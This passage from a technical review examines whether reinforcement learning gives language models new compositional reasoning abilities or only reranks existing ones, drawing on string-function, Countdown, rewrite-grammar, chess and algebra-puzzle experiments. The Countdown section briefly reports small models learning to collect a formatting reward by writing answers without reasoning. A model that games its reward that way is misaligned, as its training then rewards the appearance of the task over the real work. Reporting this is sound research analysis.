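In the calculation, the trained model's lead at one sample is about 49 points on Level 2, 25 on Level 3, 14 on Level 4 and 4 on Level 5. The Level 2 figure assumes that the base model scored about 15%, as the rejection fine-tuned model did. The leads on Levels 6 to 8 are small enough to treat as zero. For 1,024 samples, the only exact figure in the text is for Level 5, where the lead grew by about 21 points. The calculation assumes the same growth on Levels 3 to 8, and that the Level 2 lead shrinks to 10 points. It also assumes no lead on Level 1, which makes an illusion harder to produce.

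| Mix of test problems | Pooled lead, 1 sample (approximate) | Pooled lead, 1,024 samples (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| All eight levels equally | 12 | 22 |
| Half from Levels 1–2 | 16 | 17 |
| 80% from Levels 1–2 | 21 | 10 |
| 90% from Levels 1–2 | 23 | 7 |

The paper's test set has equal numbers of problems at each level. With that weighting, the average lead nearly doubles, so the overall average would probably have pointed to the new skill. The illusion appears once the two easy levels make up a little over half the problems. When 90% of the problems are easy, the average lead falls by about two thirds, even though the lead on every hard level has grown by 21 points.

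The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If the hard levels gained only half as much, the illusion would appear at about 35% easy problems instead of 52%. It is still fairly safe to conclude that an average hides the skill if enough of the benchmark consists of problems the base model can already solve. Ordinary mathematics benchmarks such as MATH-500 often contain many such problems.

The pooled lead stays positive in every row because dilution alone can't turn a lead into a deficit. The reranking illusion can therefore explain a shrinking gap, but not the crossing curves that Yue and colleagues reported.

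### Does chaining count as a new skill?

Yuan and colleagues say a model has gained a new skill when it systematically combines abilities it already has into a novel way of reasoning that lets it solve problems it couldn't solve before. They point to research on human learning, in which people acquire complex skills by combining simpler ones.

The Level 5 results satisfy one of the definition's two parts, because the trained model solved problems the base model couldn't solve within a practical number of attempts. The other part, about novel strategies, is harder to defend. The base model already solved some Level 2 problems, so it presumably chained two functions correctly now and then. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was also pretrained on a great deal of computer code, where nested function calls are common.

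A change in one habit could produce the whole pattern. Suppose that after finishing one function, the base model goes on to the next 15% of the time and otherwise stops, while the trained model always goes on. A two-function problem has one point where the base model might stop, so it reaches the second function in 15% of attempts and would soon catch up if it had hundreds of attempts. A five-function problem has four such points, and the base model gets past all of them about once in 2,000 attempts (0.15⁴). If it then gets all the functions right 4% of the time, like the trained model, it solves the problem about once in 49,000 attempts. It would have about a 2% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts.

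So raising the probability of one thing the model already did would look like reranking on Level 2 and like a new ability on Level 5. This example is simplified, since the real model also misread how functions fit together, but it shows why people can agree on the results and still disagree about whether the model learned a new skill. People who define a skill as a step in the reasoning would say that training strengthened an old one, while people who define it as the ability to solve a kind of problem would say that the model gained a new one. The second definition is more useful for predicting what a trained model can do, because nobody could have foreseen the Level 5 results from sampling the base model a thousand times.

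Some of the improvement from reinforcement learning may have come from repairing damage done in the first stage of training. That stage showed the model more than 100,000 answers in which the right thing to do was apply one function and stop. This may have taught it to stop early, which was its most common error afterwards. One could test this explanation by giving the original chat model the function definitions and asking it to work through nested problems. If it did well, that would suggest reinforcement learning restored an ability more than it taught a new one. The same repair could explain the transfer to Countdown, since a model that has unlearned stopping early on string problems might also persist longer with arithmetic.

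Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the task is artificial. It has a known list of skills, an exact answer at every step and an obvious order in which to apply the functions. In mathematics, solvers usually have to work out which theorems to use and in what order. That is much of the difficulty, and the string problems leave it out. The main experiments also used a single base model of modest size.

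### Where later experiments disagree

Several groups have since run similar experiments, and some found that reinforcement learning didn't teach composition at all. Much of the disagreement seems to depend on whether the base model ever solved a training problem by chance.

In the string experiment, two-function (Level 2) problems required chaining, but the base model solved them often enough to be rewarded regularly. If it solved each one 15% of the time, only about 7% of its groups of 16 answers would contain no success. At a success rate of 1%, roughly its level on four-function problems, 85% of groups would contain none, and the model would have far less to learn from.

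*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) started from a model that had seen only single-step programs. The researchers sampled it 512 times on each of 500 two-step tasks, and none of the 256,000 attempts was correct. Four versions of GRPO training then failed to teach it composition, as expected when there were no correct programs to reward.

Qu (2026) generalizes this in *Primitives and Paths*, classifying each pairing of model and task by whether the model can carry out the individual steps and whether it ever produces a complete solution within a realistic number of attempts. When it can do both, reinforcement learning mostly amplifies solutions the model already produces. When it can carry out the steps but rarely completes a solution, Qu calls the task "composition-limited" and includes the string experiment in this group. Qu also tested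 three small models and found that some performed every step reliably but still failed to improve, because they never sampled a complete solution during training. A modest number of worked compositions fixed this, and reinforcement learning then produced large gains.

*Select and Improve* (2026) describes its results as "in tension with" those of Yuan and colleagues. It uses problems that chain together calculations in a finite field, a number system in which results wrap around as on a clock. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts worked well if the model had already seen two-part examples, but otherwise brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part separately.

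The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Yuan and colleagues began reinforcement learning with two functions, while *Select and Improve* began with at least three parts. A model that occasionally manages two steps may almost never manage three, so the string model could earn its first rewards more easily. The newer result does challenge the simple reading of the original hypothesis, that knowing the individual steps and being rewarded for combining them is enough. The first problems must also be easy enough for the model to earn some reward.

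*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) tested a closely related task, chains of four string functions. Reinforcement learning applied directly to these chains stayed below 3% accuracy. Supervised training on composed examples alone reached about 40%, and adding reinforcement learning raised that to about 50%. Training a model to predict the text of good solutions can therefore teach composition quite well. The failure of rejection fine-tuning in the string experiment probably had more to do with the quality and variety of the model's own early answers than with learning from text in general.

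Even when a model can already solve some compositional tasks before reinforcement learning, the gain from that training may be only reranking. In *Irreducible Supervision*, a model trained on some two-step examples solved 20.4% of two-step tasks within 64 attempts. GRPO raised this by 2.1 points, but the advantage shrank with more attempts and was statistically indistinguishable from zero by 512. GRPO produced no detectable gain on three- and four-step tasks, so breaking the results down by depth revealed no hidden skill in this case.

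*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on composed tasks also improved the individual skills, while practice on individual skills might not be enough for composition. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, using string tasks modelled on the original ones. Their models learned single functions about as well from chained examples as from direct practice.

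They also found that if reinforcement learning left out a function, extra practice on that function alone didn't make up for it; the model needed to practice it in chains. This is somewhat at odds with the 64% that Yuan and colleagues measured on chains of held-out functions, which suggests that much of the ability to chain carries over to functions the model has never chained. Perhaps a general habit of working through every function accounts for most of the model's ability to chain, and practicing each function in chains makes it more reliable.

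## Countdown and rewrite grammars: results broken down by solution strategy

Yuan and colleagues sorted their string problems by depth, so every chain of three functions counted as equally hard. But problems with the same number of steps can need quite different plans, and a model may learn one plan much better than another. To detect that difference, researchers have to look at how a model solved a problem as well as whether it did.

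Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, broke down results by solution strategy for Countdown, the arithmetic game to which the string training had partly transferred. A solution is an arithmetic expression that uses every given number exactly once, and its structure shows how the solver divided up the work.

### Two shapes for the same numbers

The numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8 can make the target 25 in more than one way. One solution is (8 − 3) × (8 − 3). Its tree has the multiplication at the top and two equal branches, each subtracting 3 from 8. Another solution is (3 + 8) × 3 − 8. Its tree has the final subtraction at the top, with three of the numbers in the left branch and a single 8 in the right. Park and colleagues call the first shape balanced and the second left-heavy.

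If the target is 24, the same numbers need a much less obvious solution, 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3). The bracket equals one third, and 8 divided by one third is 24. This tree is right-heavy, with one number to the left of the top division and three to the right. All three solutions use three operations, so a breakdown by number of steps would group them together.

Park and colleagues sorted solutions by replacing the numbers with letters and merging expressions that amount to the same calculation, such as (A + B) + C and C + (A + B). This left 18 patterns for three numbers, 96 for four and 558 for five. They wrote sums and products with the larger branch on the left, so only patterns that end in a subtraction or division can be right-heavy. Models learned the shapes in the same order when the researchers reversed this rule or dropped the merging.

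Any breakdown by strategy needs a rule like this, because solutions that look different can be equivalent. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* applies one to programs that transform grids. Flipping a grid horizontally and then vertically is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees, so a two-step program may need only one step. The researchers therefore kept a program only if no shorter one gave the same results on 29 test grids.

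The choice of puzzles also matters, because most Countdown datasets keep only targets from 1 to 99, which favours addition and subtraction. In 10,000 puzzles from one such dataset, 18 of the 114 patterns for three and four numbers never appeared. Two programs for generating puzzles also ruled out fractions as intermediate results, so they could not produce 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3). When Park and colleagues trained a model on one of these datasets, its average accuracy rose smoothly even though it never learned to use most four-number patterns reliably. For their main experiments, they generated up to 4,000 training puzzles for each pattern.

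### Which shapes the models learned

The models were Qwen2.5 in three sizes, trained with GRPO on puzzles with three and four numbers. The table shows the percentage of a model's four-number solutions of each shape that were correct.

| Last operation and shape | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction, balanced | 92 | 89 | 90 |
| Subtraction, left-heavy | 81 | 78 | 84 |
| Subtraction, right-heavy | 73 | 76 | 86 |
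| Division, balanced | 88 | 85 | 91 |
| Division, left-heavy | 77 | 77 | 83 |
| Division, right-heavy | 61 | 76 | 80 |

The models learned balanced patterns first and used them most reliably. Right-heavy patterns lagged furthest behind in the smallest model, where those ending in a division were correct only 61% of the time. In the larger models, left-heavy and right-heavy patterns differed by only a few points, and for subtraction the 7B model did slightly better on the right-heavy ones. Each model size had only two or three training runs, and results varied by up to 17 points between runs, so the evidence that right-heavy patterns are harder than left-heavy ones is fairly weak except for the smallest model.

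Park and colleagues attribute the difference to the need to plan ahead. In (3 + 8) × 3 − 8, the model can work out 33 before writing the minus sign. In 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), it has to write the first division sign before working out the divisor. To test this explanation, they had a 3B model write its answers as functions, such as div(add(1, 2), 3), so that the last operation performed is always written first. Balanced patterns were still easier, but left-heavy and right-heavy ones were now about equally hard. This fits the explanation, although the 3B models' average scores for the two shapes had differed by only one or two points in ordinary notation.

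There is also some evidence from formal mathematics, where a proof often splits into two parts. Among proofs that split this way, the longer part came second in 35% of the examples used for the supervised training of Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a theorem-proving model, and in 29% of the final model's own proofs of a sample of the same theorems. The share of balanced proofs rose from 51% to 56%. The model from before reinforcement learning was not available for comparison, so the supervised training itself may have caused part of the change.

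### Larger puzzles and supervised training

The models also improved on puzzles larger than any they had trained on. The table gives results for the 1.5B model, in percent.

| Numbers in the puzzle | Base, solved within 32 samples | Trained, solved within 32 samples | Trained, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | 93 | 82 |
| 5 (not in training) | 2 | 68 | 36 |
| 6 (not in training) | 1 | 41 | 10 |

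The five-number test had ten puzzles for each of the 558 patterns, so a rise from 2% to 68% is a gain of more than 3,600 puzzles, although each was sampled only 32 times. The model produced most five-number patterns at least once fairly early in training, but learned to use them reliably much later, if at all. Balanced patterns again came first and right-heavy ones last.

Park and colleagues also used supervised training to fine-tune the 1.5B model on correct solutions to the same puzzles. Within 32 samples, this model solved 82% of the four-number puzzles but only 33% of the five-number ones, about half as many five-number puzzles as the model trained with GRPO. It also mastered the four-number patterns in the opposite order from the GRPO model, with right-heavy ones first and balanced ones last.

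They conclude that the order of learning comes from reinforcement learning and not from the task. That may be right, but the comparison changes several things at once. The fine-tuned model wrote its answer without any reasoning, there was only one run, and the model did so badly that they lowered the standard for mastering a pattern from 80% correct to 50%. When they added reasoning, as random failed attempts before the right answer, the model solved only 25% of the four-number puzzles.

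### Patterns left out of training

In another experiment, Park and colleagues removed the pattern A/B + C from the training puzzles, along with 14 four-number patterns that contain it or turn into it after one step. They then drew 1,024 answers to each test puzzle from each of the two models, base and trained. Each pattern had ten test puzzles, so each model gave 10,240 answers per pattern. The table shows how many answers correctly used the missing pattern on puzzles that required it.

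| Pattern missing from training | Base | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| A/B + C | 127 | 5,631 |
| A/B + C/D | 24 | 7,159 |
| A×B + C/D | 32 | 6,570 |
| A − B/C − D | 27 | 5,078 |
| A/(B + C) + D | 0 | 619 |
| A/(B/C + D) | 0 | 438 |
| (A/B + C)/D | 0 | 21 |

The base model could already write these patterns, but it rarely used them where they were needed. Over the whole test set it wrote A/B + C 1,335 times, and only 127 of those were correct answers to puzzles that needed the pattern. After training, it wrote the pattern 5,705 times, and 5,631 of those were correct answers to such puzzles. In most cases, training made the model more likely to do something it already did occasionally, which counts as reranking by the strict definition. But for three of the 15 patterns, including A/(B + C) + D, the base model had no correct use in 10,240 attempts.

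But the base models' rare successes don't show much skill. Four numbers allow at most 2,304 expressions, and the base models tended to guess several in each answer until they reached the length limit. A pass@k curve with a large k would count any correct guess as a success, while the counts for each pattern show that the models mostly used the patterns in the wrong places.

Averaging over the 15 missing patterns would also hide how uneven the gains were. The two balanced four-number patterns, A/B + C/D and A×B + C/D, improved most. The next best, A − B/C − D, is labelled right-heavy, but a model can write it from left to right without planning a bracket. Its success therefore supports the explanation about planning ahead better than the one based on shape labels.

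Hard patterns also helped in training. The reward included 0.1 for correct formatting, and small models often learned to collect it by writing an answer without any reasoning. All three 1.5B runs trained without the right-heavy subtraction and division patterns never moved past this, and neither did the three trained only on three-number puzzles, but all three trained only on four-number puzzles did.

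### Learning which strategy to use

A breakdown by strategy can also show that a large gain involved no new strategy. *Select and Improve* uses two kinds of arithmetic problem. One kind asks for the result of a calculation, and the other gives the result and asks for the starting number. The researchers first taught models to work forwards through the steps, backwards from the end, or both, then used reinforcement learning to train them on longer problems. The table shows the models' percentage accuracy on the longer problems before and after reinforcement learning.

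| Strategies taught | All problems | Find the result | Find the starting number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5 → 50.8 | 11.9 → 11.6 | 38.9 → 96.0 |
| Forward only | 57.0 → 58.3 | 97.1 → 99.3 | 10.7 → 11.0 |
| Both | 47.0 → 95.7 | 64.3 → 97.1 | 27.1 → 94.1 |

The backward-only model's average score doubled, but all of the gain came from one kind of problem. The model taught both strategies at first chose between them at random, but within about 40 training steps it learned which strategy suited which problems. It then got better at carrying them out. None of the models found a strategy it had not been taught.

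When 90% of the training problems suited forward reasoning, about 90% of the model's answers used it. The model still used backward reasoning where that worked better, and it solved nearly every problem. Counting strategies without looking at the problems could therefore be misleading, because the count alone makes it look as if the model was losing backward reasoning.

### A model whose entire training is known

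Both experiments started from Qwen2.5, and nobody outside its developer can fully check its pretraining data. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem by pretraining their own model. It is tiny by current standards, with 12 layers and roughly 38 million parameters, and was pretrained only on strings of letters changing according to fixed rules.

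Each of 20 letters can expand into one to three longer strings, and each of those strings can contract back into its letter. In one set of rules, a expands to qs, q to nd and s to iq. The model was pretrained on long chains of random expansions and contractions, with one rule applied per step. In reinforcement learning, it had to contract a long string to a single letter. For ndiq, it could write qiq, then qs, then a. It earned a reward if the format and the final letter were correct, whether or not the intermediate steps followed the rules.

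Because the rules are known, a program can classify every step the model writes:

| Type of step | Example | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive | nd → q | Applies one rule |
| Macro | nds → a | Does nd → q and then qs → a in one step |
| Parallel | ndiq → qs | Does nd → q and iq → s at the same time |
| Spurious | nd → s | No combination of rules allows it |

Answers could be at most 256 tokens long. On the harder problems, the ordinary solution, with one rule per step, was too long, so a model could solve them only by taking shortcuts. Abdulsalam and colleagues tested the base model on 80 such problems that it had not seen in training, in five groups of 16. The table gives the number it solved.

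| Samples per problem | Group 1 (easiest) | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 256 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |

The base model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 samples per problem. After reinforcement learning, the model could reliably solve problems in these groups with only 16 samples.

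The length limit is responsible for part of this gap. With longer answers, the base model might have solved some of the same problems one rule at a time, so allowing longer answers may have improved its results more than drawing more samples. The trained model clearly gained the ability to solve these problems in fewer steps. The base model's successes in the easiest group also suggest that it already took occasional shortcuts, valid or not.

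### How the shortcuts developed

At first, reinforcement learning mainly made the model better at ordinary steps. Macros began to increase after about 5,000 training iterations and overtook ordinary steps at about 12,500, while parallel steps appeared later. An accuracy score would not have shown this change of method. By the end, the model was mostly reusing macros from earlier checkpoints, so it had built up a stock of shortcuts.

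Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained a control model on the same problems by rejection fine-tuning, the method that did badly in the string experiment. The control improved faster at first, especially on easier problems, but then levelled off and was overtaken by the model trained with GRPO. The control tried plenty of shortcuts, but many of them broke the rules.

A small example shows why this can happen. Suppose a model writes four answers to a problem and two are correct. An invalid shortcut appears in one of the correct answers and in both wrong ones. Rejection fine-tuning discards the wrong answers and copies the shortcut along with the rest of the correct one. GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1, so the shortcut's total is 1 − 2 = −1, and training makes it less likely. In general, for a group of G answers with n correct ones, the push on any feature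 is proportional to

√(n(G − n)) · [k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)]

where k⁺ is the number of correct answers that contain the feature and k⁻ the number of wrong answers that do. GRPO therefore favours whatever is more common in correct answers than in wrong ones.

This supports the earlier suggestion about the string experiment, that wrong answers help a model unlearn shortcuts that only sometimes work. However, the formula leaves out some parts of the training method. The difference also isn't fundamental, since rejection fine-tuning with unlimited samples and very small updates would push the model in the same direction as reinforcement learning.

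### What knowing the pretraining data settles

In the rewriting experiment, the model can't have memorised macros or parallel steps during pretraining, because every step in the pretraining data applied exactly one rule. When a public model starts solving nested string functions, however, it may be using a skill it had already learned from similar pretraining data, such as computer code. Sampling the model a thousand times can't rule this out, because a model may have learned something that it almost never produces.

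The pretraining data is fully known, so the experiment rules out the possibility that the model copied macros from it. But the base model might still have been able to produce a macro, because a model can generalise beyond what it has seen, and a macro is little more than two ordinary steps with the line between them left out. A sceptic could therefore still argue that reinforcement learning only made rare shortcuts common.

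Abdulsalam and colleagues also varied how strongly the pretraining data favoured contractions. When the data favoured them only weakly, reinforcement learning never reliably produced macros or parallel steps. In a control, they matched the total number of contractions in a more successful run but made them less likely to follow one another, and this model did about as badly as the one trained on weakly favoured contractions. The base model evidently needed practice at several contractions in a row, which agrees with Kong and colleagues' finding that models can learn more from chained examples than from isolated steps.

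In another experiment with fully controlled data, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL*) found that models could carry their reasoning over to an unfamiliar context only if pretraining had included at least a little of that context.

### What a small system leaves out

The drawback of this control is that the task has little in common with ordinary reasoning. A macro such as nds → a is a fixed string that the model could memorize, whereas a mathematical strategy has to work with combinations of numbers and symbols the solver has never seen.

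Abdulsalam and colleagues addressed this with a second task, simplifying logical circuits, in which the variable names changed every time. They used a pretrained language model, so earlier exposure is again a partial concern, although they hid the names of the logical operations. The training problems had required two shortcuts, and after reinforcement learning the model used them correctly in 42 of 42 cases, so what it learned carried over to new variables. It also used a closely related shortcut, which training had not required, in 7 of 9 cases. It did not use a different kind of shortcut, replacing "(X and Y) or X" with X, in any of the 11 cases where this was possible.

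Chess is a compromise between control and realism. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models from scratch on records of human games, then fine-tuned them and used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. They could calculate the probability a model gave to every legal move before and after reinforcement learning. On easy puzzles, this training mostly raised the probability of correct moves the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it more often moved an unlikely correct move into the model's top three choices, but also more often raised the probability of a wrong move the model already preferred. Shen and colleagues think this mixture explains why their larger models hardly improved when given 16 attempts per puzzle, which would be an example of the cancellation described earlier.

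However, the definition of an unlikely move is broad, covering any move with a probability below 5%. A model that gives a move a 4% chance will play it at least once in 64 attempts about 93% of the time, so some of these discoveries could still be reranking.

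## Algebra puzzles: training on single steps and testing on chains

When the model in the string-function experiment practised only single functions, it hardly got better at chaining them. In February 2026, Wang and colleagues reported nearly the opposite after training models on single operations from four invented systems of algebra. The models then solved many chains of operations that they had previously failed in all 128 attempts. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model can gain new abilities just by becoming more reliable at each step.

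### Four invented systems

A program called Algebrarium generates the problems and checks the answers. Each system has a rule for combining two elements into a third of the same kind.

| System | Elements | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted history | Moves forward or back, with coded distances | Add the moves | FWD (ad) + BACK (ef) = BACK (ec) |
| Enigma | Three letters | Add letter by letter, wrapping round after Z | A,C,Z + B,B,C = B,D,B |
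| Knitting | Strings of k and p, with capitals for the reverse actions | Join the strings, then cancel neighbours that undo each other | kp + PK = nothing |
| Rubik's Cube | Lists of face turns | Join the lists, then cancel, merge and sort the turns | R + R2 = R# |

In the first system, the letters a to g stand for the digits 0 to 6 in base 7. So "ad" is 0 × 7 + 3 = 3, and "ef" is 4 × 7 + 5 = 33. Going 3 forward and 33 back leaves you 30 behind the start. Since 30 = 4 × 7 + 2, the answer is BACK (ec).

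The Rubik's Cube system is easier than its name suggests, because its rules only simplify a list of moves. The model has to keep careful track of the list, but it doesn't have to picture a cube. For example, repeating R and then U 105 times returns every piece of a real cube to its starting position, but under these rules none of those moves cancel.

Wang and colleagues trained the models on 3,200 single-operation problems from each system, using GRPO for 100 steps. They tested on 800 chains of two to five operations, with 50 chains of each length per system. The six models were chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 3 to 12 billion parameters.

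### The product rule

If a problem takes M steps, and the model gets each one right independently of the others, its chance of solving the whole problem is the product of the step probabilities:

p = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_M

If a model has a 0.3 chance of getting each of five steps right, its chance p of getting all five right is 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024. If training raises the chance per step to 0.7, p rises to 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. Each step is then 2.3 times as likely to succeed, and the whole chain is 69 times as likely. Wang and colleagues call this effect the "multiplicative barrier" and think it explains why a model that can do every step may still seem unable to do the whole problem.

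To test the rule, they gave the models each step of a chain separately, with the correct result of the previous step filled in. They multiplied the steps' success rates and compared the product with the success rate on the whole chain. The correlations were between 0.69 and 0.96 for the Qwen models and the trained models. Several untrained Llama and Gemma models were close to zero on both measures.

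These strong correlations don't show that the rule's predictions are accurate. If a model solved chains exactly half as often as the product predicts, the correlation would still be perfect. Longer chains also tend to score lower on both measures, which raises the correlation whenever the data mix several lengths. The paper's description of the relation between steps and chains as "strictly governed" is therefore too strong.

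The paper's other close match is less informative. Predicted pass@k curves agreed almost perfectly with the measured ones, but Wang and colleagues had calculated the predictions from the average success rates over 128 samples per problem. The match therefore checks the arithmetic of pass@k but does not show how the models reason.

### From unsolvable to solvable

Wang and colleagues define a problem as unsolvable for a model if the model's probability of solving it is below about 0.023, and as solvable if that probability is at least 0.125. In the experiment, a problem counted as unsolvable if all 128 samples failed, and as solvable if at least 16 succeeded. The lower threshold comes from the statistical rule of thumb that after zero successes in n attempts, the true probability is probably below 3/n, which is about 0.023 for 128 attempts.

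The definition of "unsolvable" can conflict with how it is measured. A problem with p = 0.02 is unsolvable by definition, but the model would solve it at least once in 128 attempts about 92% of the time. "Solvable" is also a modest standard, since at p = 0.125 a model fails all eight attempts about a third of the time.

Reinforcement learning made 22.6% of the base-unsolved problems solvable, and the trained models' average success probability on these was 0.60. Going from no successes in 128 attempts to 16 or more is far too big a change to be luck. The 0.60 average slightly overstates the method's benefit because it excludes the other 77% of base-unsolved problems, on which the models improved less or not at all.

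The product rule can explain the high average without the sudden "phase transition" that Wang and colleagues see in it. As the chance of success per step goes from 0.3 to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, success on a five-step chain goes from 0.2% to 3%, 17% and 59%. The rise is steep but smooth, and it looks sudden mainly if you measure only before and after training.

The trained models scored well above the base models across the range of sample counts, so the overall averages didn't create a reranking illusion here. The breakdown also shows that part of the gain came from problems the base models had never solved in 128 attempts.

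### How many attempts make an ability new

A model with a success probability of about 0.0024 on a problem would solve it at least once in 128 samples about 27% of the time, and at least once in 1,024 samples about 92% of the time. Wang and colleagues write that this probability results in zero successes in 128 samples, which is usually but not always true. The table shows the same calculation for other chain lengths, with a chance per step of 0.3 before training and 0.7 afterwards.

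| Steps | Success before | Success after | Base solves it within 128 samples | Base solves it within 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 49% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 34% | 97% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 24% | 65% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 17% | 27% | 92% |
| 8 | 0.007% | 5.8% | 0.8% | 6.5% |

With 128 samples for each of 100 five-step problems like this, the base model would find no correct answer to about 73 of them, and an evaluator would report up to 73 new abilities. With 1,024 samples each, it would find no correct answer to about eight, and the evaluator would conclude that training had mostly reranked answers the model already had. The models and training are the same in both cases, so the different conclusions come only from the number of samples.

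Chain length matters just as much, because the same improvement per step looks like reranking on two-step problems but like a new ability on eight-step problems.

The 22.6% figure therefore applies to a budget of 128 samples. The base models could probably solve some of those problems with 1,024. Drawing more samples from the base models on just these problems would show how many, and would take fairly little compute.

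### Is a sharper step a new ability?

Wang and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning may not add any new knowledge. They describe it as amplifying single steps and, because of the product rule, working as a "creator" of abilities on whole tasks. By their definition, a model lacks an ability if it can't produce a solution "despite exhaustive sampling".

Long chains provide the best support for this view. On a 20-step problem, a model with a 0.3 chance of getting each step right would need about 86 billion attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. At 0.7 per step, it would need about 3,800. For any limit on attempts you consider reasonable, there is some chain length at which the trained model can solve the problem within the limit and the base model can't. Calling this "reranking" is accurate in a sense but would badly mislead anyone trying to predict what the trained model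 can do.

However, the product rule contradicts the strongest version of the claim. If any step has no chance of success, the product is zero, and making the other steps more reliable doesn't help. If every step has some chance, so does the whole chain. The proposed mechanism therefore only works on problems that the base model could already solve with enough attempts.

There is also some doubt about what the models learned. Every training problem was a single operation, yet the average reward started near zero before rising sharply. The models evidently failed single steps at first, at least by the scoring rule, which required a boxed answer that exactly matched the expected one. A model that correctly worked out "30 back" but didn't put it back into code would have scored zero.

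Learning the answer format could produce much the same result without making any step more reliable. Suppose a model gets 90% of steps right but writes the final answer in the required format only once in 200 attempts. It would solve a five-step chain 0.3% of the time. After learning the format, it would solve the same chain 59% of the time, which is close to the average that Wang and colleagues report. Comparing chains of different lengths could distinguish the two explanations, because learning the format multiplies the success rate by the same factor at every length, while more reliable steps multiply it by a larger factor on longer chains. The 22.6% figure pools all the lengths, so it can't show which happened.

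Training seems to have given these models new abilities within a stated budget, provided the gain wasn't mostly formatting. But 128 failures don't show that the base models lacked these abilities altogether.

### Skills that got worse

Wang and colleagues also compared each single-step skill before and after training. Most skills improved. The Llama and Gemma models made large gains on their weakest skills but clearly got worse at some they had already mastered. The Qwen models lost much less.

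The paper attributes the losses to the training objective, which is the average reward over all problems. If training raises success by 20 points on 90% of the problems and lowers it by 30 points on the rest, the average still rises by 15 points, so the objective doesn't prevent the losses. Some of the pattern is unavoidable, since a skill that starts at 100% can only stay the same or get worse, but this doesn't explain why Qwen's strong skills held up better.

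The product rule magnifies losses as well as gains. If accuracy on a skill falls from 100% to 70%, accuracy on a five-step chain that uses it at every step falls from 100% to 17%. Some chains that the base models could solve may therefore have become unsolvable. The 22.6% figure includes only chains that became solvable, so it doesn't show how many were lost.

### Why single steps helped here and not with strings

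Wang and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues both think that reinforcement learning creates new abilities, and Wang and colleagues cite Yuan and colleagues' string-function experiment as support. But the two groups' results point to different training problems. After practising only single string functions, Yuan and colleagues' model got about 90% of them right. The product rule then predicts 81% on chains of two and 73% on chains of three, but the model scored under 25% on chains of two and close to zero on chains of three.

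Qu provides an even clearer exception. One operation moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, so applying them in that order turns 41725 into 17254 and then 47254. Three small models learned to perform each operation almost perfectly. On chains that mixed the two, none of them succeeded in 9,600 attempts, although the product rule would predict success nearly every time.

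Qu also found the opposite failure. Some models that had seen the second operation only inside chains got it wrong almost every time when asked for it alone, yet used it correctly in some complete solutions. Testing each step separately can therefore underestimate a model's skill as well as overestimate it.

The product rule leaves out the ability to chain. A slightly better version would be

p = s^M × c^(M − 1)

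where s is the chance of getting a step right and c is the chance of passing correctly from one step to the next. For the string model, s = 0.9 and a score under 25% on two-step chains put c below about 0.31. On three-step chains, the formula then gives at most 7%, which is roughly in line with the near-zero result. This is still a simplification, because the strings can get longer and harder to process along the way.

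Practice on single steps mainly raises s, which produces large gains on chains if c is already close to 1, as in the algebra puzzles. If c is low, most chains will still fail however accurate the single steps become. The string model also had less to gain than the algebra models, which started training near zero. Its accuracy on single functions started at roughly 75%, so even with perfect chaining, the rise to 90% would have lifted accuracy on two-step chains only from 56% to 81%.

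Other experiments with single-step training help to show when it works.

| Task | Model before single-step training | Chains tested | Effect on chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra puzzles | Chat models | 2–5 operations in one system | 22.6% of base-unsolved problems became solvable |
| String functions | Chat model fine-tuned on single functions | 2 or more functions | Under 25% at two, near zero beyond |
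| String functions, with earlier practice at chaining | Model fine-tuned on chains of three | 4 functions | 4.8% → 14.8% |
| Data structures | Chat models | Up to 30 insertions and deletions | Little or no gain |

The third row comes from Kong and colleagues, whose model had first learned from worked examples of chains. Single-step practice then tripled its accuracy on longer chains. By the product rule, accuracy would triple if each step became only about a third more reliable. Practising on chains for the same number of training steps raised accuracy much further, to 42.6%, so even this model had a lot to learn about chaining.

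The last row comes from *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, in which models had to keep track of a list or tree as items were inserted and deleted. Training on single operations helped a little when the chain repeated one kind of operation, and hardly at all when it mixed insertions and deletions. This training also failed on a task that split into branches and merged them again, even though the models were nearly perfect at the single steps.

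The researchers offer a theorem to explain this. If a model gets a fraction ε of single steps wrong, and the practice problems match the situations that come up in the chain, it fails a chain of T steps at most T × ε of the time. With a 2% error rate per step, it fails a five-step chain at most 10% of the time. But if the chain leads to situations that were rare in practice, the limit becomes much weaker, and for branching tasks it can disappear.

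By this account, the algebra puzzles are well suited to single-step training because each answer is an element of the same system, so it can go straight into the next operation, and the chains are short. A model can also solve them without going step by step. For a chain of Enigma operations, it can add up each column of letters in one go, as in a long sum.

### Could the base models already chain?

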